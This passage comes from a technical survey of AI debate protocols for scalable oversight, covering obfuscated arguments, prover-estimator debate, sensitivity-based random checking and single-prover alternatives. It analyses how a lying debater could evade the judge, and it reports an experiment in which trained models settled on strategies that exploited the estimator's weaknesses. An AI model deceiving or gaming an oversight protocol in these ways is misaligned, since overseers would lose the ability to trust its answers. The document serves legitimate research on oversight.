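r = 192 × d² × ln 100 = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

human answers to settle one disputed step. For K = 10, the number is about 2 billion. To be 99% sure of the verdict, a judge who gets each debate right only three fifths of the time would have to take a majority over roughly 130 debates, which could mean 2.6 billion answers even for K = 1.

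The numbers are so large because the judge is looking for tiny errors. Alice loses if her probability differs from the sample by 1/600 or more, and in the proof an honest Alice has to know the true probability to within 1/1,200. It is hard to imagine a model predicting human opinion that well. The proof also uses more answers than it needs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same guarantee with a sixth as many, about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem by computer, and they advise readers to trust its constants over the different ones in the paper.

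"Constant" here means only that the number of questions does not grow with T. If a procedure asks people fewer than 20 million questions, running it directly, with one person answering each question, takes fewer questions than settling a single disputed debate. Running it directly would also be right more often, since the theorem assumes a procedure that is correct at least two thirds of the time. The noisy theorem is best read as a proof that the number of questions can stay bounded at all. The version with fixed answers needs only one question and is much closer to something people could use, but it assumes that human judgment has no noise.

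### When the human version is too long

In both versions, the honest debater has to carry out the whole computation in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by the team behind the 2023 paper, explains why the debater may not be able to do this. A model may have learned shortcuts in training that give it the answer quickly through steps that no person could judge. A version that people can check should exist, and on the usual assumptions about computation it is only polynomially longer. But if the length is squared, a computation of a million steps becomes one of a trillion, and the debater has to write them all out. A tree of claims with ten branches at each of 20 levels has 10²⁰ steps at the bottom, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion steps per second.

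Alice can write less by expanding only the step that Bob disputes. She first writes a million steps that only an AI system can judge. Bob picks one, Alice breaks it into a million steps that people can judge, and Bob picks one of those. In total, she writes two million steps instead of a trillion.

This brings obfuscated arguments back. Alice's short version can include claims whose truth neither debater knows, such as "there is no factor in this range". She asserts all of them. Bob knows that at least one is false but not which, so he would have to expand them all, which would again take a trillion steps.

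The post explores one way out, in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. In the factoring case, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. He knows the answer and the copy doesn't, so he can catch her if she bluffs. This works only if Bob can make questions with known answers that look just like the real ones. Making such questions is infeasible for some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that is hard to reverse. A commenter asked what happens if the copy says that it doesn't know. The reply was that this should count against Alice only if Bob's question and the real one are equally hard, and that the team did not know how to state that condition in a useful form.

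## For which questions can limited debaters still reach the right answer?

An obfuscated argument defeats Bob because he has to name the false sub-claim. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Bob only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to show which of his estimates are wrong.

### Making Alice find the mistake

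Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The debate runs through d levels of sub-claims:

1. Alice answers the main question. Bob gives a probability for each answer, and Alice earns a small starting reward in proportion to the probability he gives hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
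3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. The protocol draws a yes or no for each one from these probabilities, and an agreed rule, such as "all must be true", combines the draws into an answer to the current claim.
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns the drawn answer (1 or 0) minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed.
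5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2. At the bottom level, a person's answer replaces the draw.

The stake grows by a fixed factor ρ at each level and reaches 1 at the bottom.

In the factoring argument with ten ranges, Bob's quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so he gives Alice's answer a probability of 0 and she gets no starting reward. For the ranges, he says that exactly one of her ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% probability of being true, but they are never all true together, so the draw always agrees with the 0 he gave her answer.

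Suppose Alice picks a range, says that 90% is too low, and a person checks it. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and one time out of ten she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. She can do better only if she knows something about where the factor is.

### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. If the number is prime, he can still say that exactly one range contains a factor. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each range, and after six levels he may be off by only a millionth on any single claim.

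Stability limits how fast Bob's error can shrink. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for every sub-claim is within ε of the truth, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. If all ten sub-claims must be true, ρ = 10. The original paper compared probabilities that depended on the answers drawn so far. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in that definition and compares the overall probability of each sub-claim instead.

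Let e_k be Bob's error on the claim under debate with k levels left, when the stake is ρ⁻ᵏ. An honest Alice always picks the sub-claim where he is most wrong, so on average she earns at least

ρ⁻ᵏ(e_k − ρe_{k−1}) = ρ⁻ᵏe_k − ρ⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾e_{k−1}

in that round, and e₀ when a person judges the last claim. When we add up the rounds, everything cancels except ρ⁻ᵈe_d. Bob's error on the main claim costs her only ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾e_d of her starting reward, so he can't gain by lying. An honest Alice earns at least ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ in total.

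If Alice's answers are wrong on a share γ of questions, a good enough Bob can limit her average reward to (1 − γ)ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ + η, where a large enough Bob makes η as small as we like. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. In its sketch of a safety case based on debate, UK AISI therefore treats stability as a condition for usefulness more than for safety, since the protocol gives no answer on unstable questions.

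### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee holds only on average. Alice earns the most by being right on nearly all questions, but the outcome of a single debate may still be misleading. Her incentive to be right can also be small. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns 1/256, and she loses about 1/2,560 if she is wrong on a tenth of all questions.

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The proof gives him a circuit of size proportional to q2³ᵠnd²/η², where n is the length of the question and each gate may consult Alice. The factor 2³ᵠ, which comes from representing a probability for every combination of answers to the q sub-claims, is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. Bob therefore needs only "slightly more compute than Alice" when q is very small.

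The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find this Bob. Its algorithm starts with all combinations equally likely and looks for a test, using Alice's abilities, that can tell Bob's probabilities from the truth. It then corrects the probabilities and repeats until no such test works. The limited number of corrections keeps the circuit small, but each one requires the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm "cannot be run", so training would have to find Bob some other way.

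Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, so the paper recommends several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this on reading-comprehension questions, updating Bob five times as often as Alice. The models settled on strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say small scale is not the only cause. But they started from a model with only about a billion parameters, and they trained Bob on correct labels for the sub-claims instead of the rewards in the theorem. Their result is a reason for caution with small models, but it is weak evidence about how a frontier model would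 do.

### Picking a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) does away with Bob's probabilities. Three of its four authors had found the error in the earlier definition of stability. In the new protocol, everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining sub-claims and a limit on ρ. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim and answers every sub-claim. She loses at once if her answers, combined by the rule, don't give the answer she has already claimed.
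2. Bob checks whether the split is too sensitive to errors. If it is, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities worked out from the structure of the split, and the debate moves there.

After d levels, a person answers the remaining claim, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption, and the agreed rule is to accept it if most of 99 published studies are correct and support it. She says that 66 meet both conditions. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Without knowing anything about the studies, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of picking a false one. If Alice had said that only 50 meet both conditions, a single false claim would be enough to reverse the result, and Bob's chance could be as low as 2%.

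Fractional block sensitivity measures this difference. A block is a set of sub-claims, and it is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them changes the combined answer. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B. Then

ρ = max Σ w_B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 and, for every sub-claim i, Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1.

ρ is the largest total weight we can assign to sensitive blocks when the blocks containing any one sub-claim can have a combined weight of at most 1. With 66 supporting studies, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each supporting study is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ = 50. Bob can prove his objection to the judge by listing those 50 blocks.

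This is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each sub-claim a weight tᵢ:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1.

Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/Σtⱼ. With 66 supporting studies, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 studies get zero, so Bob picks uniformly at random from the 66. In general, the program can have up to 2ᵠ constraints, so Bob needs either a small q or a rule as simple as majority voting.

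### Why a lie gets caught

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. Let B be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly. Correcting all of them would make the rule give the true answer, which is different from hers, so B is a sensitive block. By the dual program, the weights in B add up to at least 1. If Bob had no grounds to object, all the weights together add up to at most ρ. So

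P(Bob picks a sub-claim in B) = Σ_{i in B} tᵢ / Σ tⱼ ≥ 1/ρ.

The debate has then moved to another false answer, and the same argument applies. Unless she has already lost, Alice is still defending a false answer after d levels with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, and the person at the end then contradicts her.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. Since (63/64)²⁹³ is just under 0.01, 293 runs catch a lie with 99% probability, and each run needs one human answer. Exhaustively checking a tree with 99 branches at each of three levels would need 99³ = 970,299 human answers.

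If Alice knows the answers to the sub-claims and has a split within the limit, she wins every run by being honest, whatever Bob does. Honesty is therefore her best strategy on every such question, not just on average. But if exactly 50 of the 99 studies support the assumption, the true answer is "yes", but she can't defend it with this split. She can't defend "no" either, so her loss doesn't show that "no" is right. The factoring argument fails in the same way. Its ρ is 10, so with a limit of 4, Bob objects to it whether or not the number is prime, and Alice has to find a better argument.

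The theorem also treats human judgment as a fixed function. If people gave a random wrong answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 runs. Putting each question to five people and taking the majority answer would cut that chance to about 0.3%, but only if their errors were independent.

### How much better could another protocol do?

Another protocol could do only somewhat better on the same tree of claims. The lower bound in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* treats an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see the whole tree, talk to Alice as much as they like, and put questions to the human oracle. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is right with probability 1 − δ must ask at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ questions. In our example, a checker with 99% reliability must ask at least 63 questions, compared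 with 293 in the protocol.

At a single split, the proof picks a sensitive block B at random, with probability proportional to its weight w_B. Each question is in the block with probability at most 1/ρ, so the probability that at least one of m questions is in it is at most m/ρ. If none is, reversing every answer in the block would reverse the result without the checker noticing. Over d levels the sensitivities multiply, which replaces ρ by ρᵈ.

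The bound assumes that human judgment is a black box and that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. If a claim has 99 sub-claims that all come down to the same question, one answer settles the claim. The bound also applies only to one particular tree, so Alice might still find a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion.

Doubly-efficient debate satisfies the bound even though its judge asks a person only one question, because the bound also counts Bob's questions and Bob checks every leaf. If he can predict human answers with little compute, checking 970,299 leaves is reasonable, and needing one human answer is better than needing 293. With ten levels, Bob would have to check about 9 × 10¹⁹ leaves, while the sampling protocol would need about 4.8 million runs.

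### Is the second debater necessary?

In the new protocol, Bob only solves a linear program and picks at random, which the judge's own computer could do. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves more generally that, in its model, any debate whose honest opponent is efficient can be turned into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) set out to remove the second debater in *How to Avoid Debate*, because debate relies on two equally able models, one of them truthful. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown that no single-prover protocol can work efficiently for every computation that consults an oracle, so the paper looks at two special cases.

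In the first, the computation is ε-robust, meaning its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover lists every question to the oracle and its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic code that commits her to the list. She then proves, with a standard cryptographic method, that the computation gives the claimed result with those answers. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them with the oracle. If more than a fraction ε are false, his sample misses every false one with probability at most e⁻², about 14%, and he can lower this by checking more entries. This version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions that work against unlimited provers, but those versions take the verifier more time.

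The two approaches are closely related. If every true claim in our three-level tree has 66 supporting sub-claims out of 99, a liar has to falsify at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 leaves, or about 0.5%. Uniform spot checks would then need about 900 questions to reach 99% confidence. Bob needs fewer because he looks only at sub-claims that Alice says support her. The single prover also has to carry out the whole computation, whereas Bob doesn't need it all laid out in advance.

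In the second case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and one query at a random point is enough. This could work for a database, which anyone can extend to a polynomial, although the verifier then needs a trustworthy source for the extension's values. It doesn't work for human judgment, for the same reason that IP = PSPACE doesn't apply to it.

The first experiments had modest results. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), a single-prover protocol took the verifier less work than direct evaluation on the largest circuits, but the prover did about 60 times the work of direct evaluation. The test circuits took a majority over sampled answers, and the verifier could have estimated that majority without a prover by asking roughly as many questions as it asked in the protocol.

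### Progress on AISI's problems

Most of the debate problems on UK AISI's list concern the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate. The clearest progress is on AISI's question of whether there is a better definition of stability. Fractional block sensitivity is a strong candidate. It is exactly equivalent to the corrected definition, and the lower bound shows that it determines how much work it takes to check a given tree when human judgment is a black box.

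AISI also asked whether anyone could reduce the amount of computation the estimator needs or prove that it can't be reduced. The new protocol avoids this question because Bob no longer estimates anything. It also doesn't need the exponential-time existence proof, which AISI suspects is unavoidable in prover-estimator debate, and Alice no longer has to work out where Bob's probabilities are most wrong. All three questions remain open for the original protocol.

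Neither protocol brings back counterarguments, because Bob never makes an argument of his own. The only trace of cross-examination in prover-estimator debate is at the bottom level, where a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence. Alice can still use "the iceberg" in one sense in one sub-claim and in another sense in the next. UK AISI acknowledges this gap in prover-estimator debate. The new protocol has it too, since each run follows a single path and nobody compares neighbouring sub-claims.

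Unstable steps are less of a problem than they first appear. AISI's example is an argument that begins by restating the question. A bad restatement ruins everything after it. Suppose the restatement must be right and most of the 99 studies must support the claim. The restatement is a sensitive block by itself, so it adds exactly 1 to ρ, which rises from about 3.9 to 4.9. Debaters can handle one or two such steps, but not twenty at the same level. AISI had hoped to prove something different, that avoiding deliberate mistakes requires less stability than avoiding all mistakes, but none of these papers attempts to prove this.

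The 2025 paper makes arguments stable by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence, but it warns that questions to the oracle can't establish whether the evidence is independent. The new protocol doesn't need Alice's errors to be independent. If 40 of her 66 studies rely on the same faulty dataset, Bob is more likely to pick a bad one. But the protocol assumes that the agreed rule gives the right answer when all the sub-answers are right. Whether a majority of studies is good evidence depends on how independent they are, so independence still matters when choosing the rule.

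These models do not address systematic human error, because they all define the right answer at the bottom of the tree as whatever the human oracle says. If people wrongly trust the faulty dataset, Alice wins those runs however often Bob picks the bad studies. Irving makes the broader point that, even before a debate begins, systematic bias can spoil the computation that debate is meant to speed up. AISI has suggested letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong, but none of these papers contains a protocol for doing so.

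AISI would also accept honesty, a weaker goal than correctness, where debate returns a model's real best guess when it can't be sure of the answer. Its tentative definition requires that no small circuit able to consult the model can do much better than chance at telling correct runs of the computation from incorrect ones. Bob's probabilities in prover-estimator debate already meet a similar standard, because Alice can't tell them from the truth on average. But both protocols guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she knows the answer to every sub-claim that might come up, so a model that can only make an educated guess has no such guarantee.
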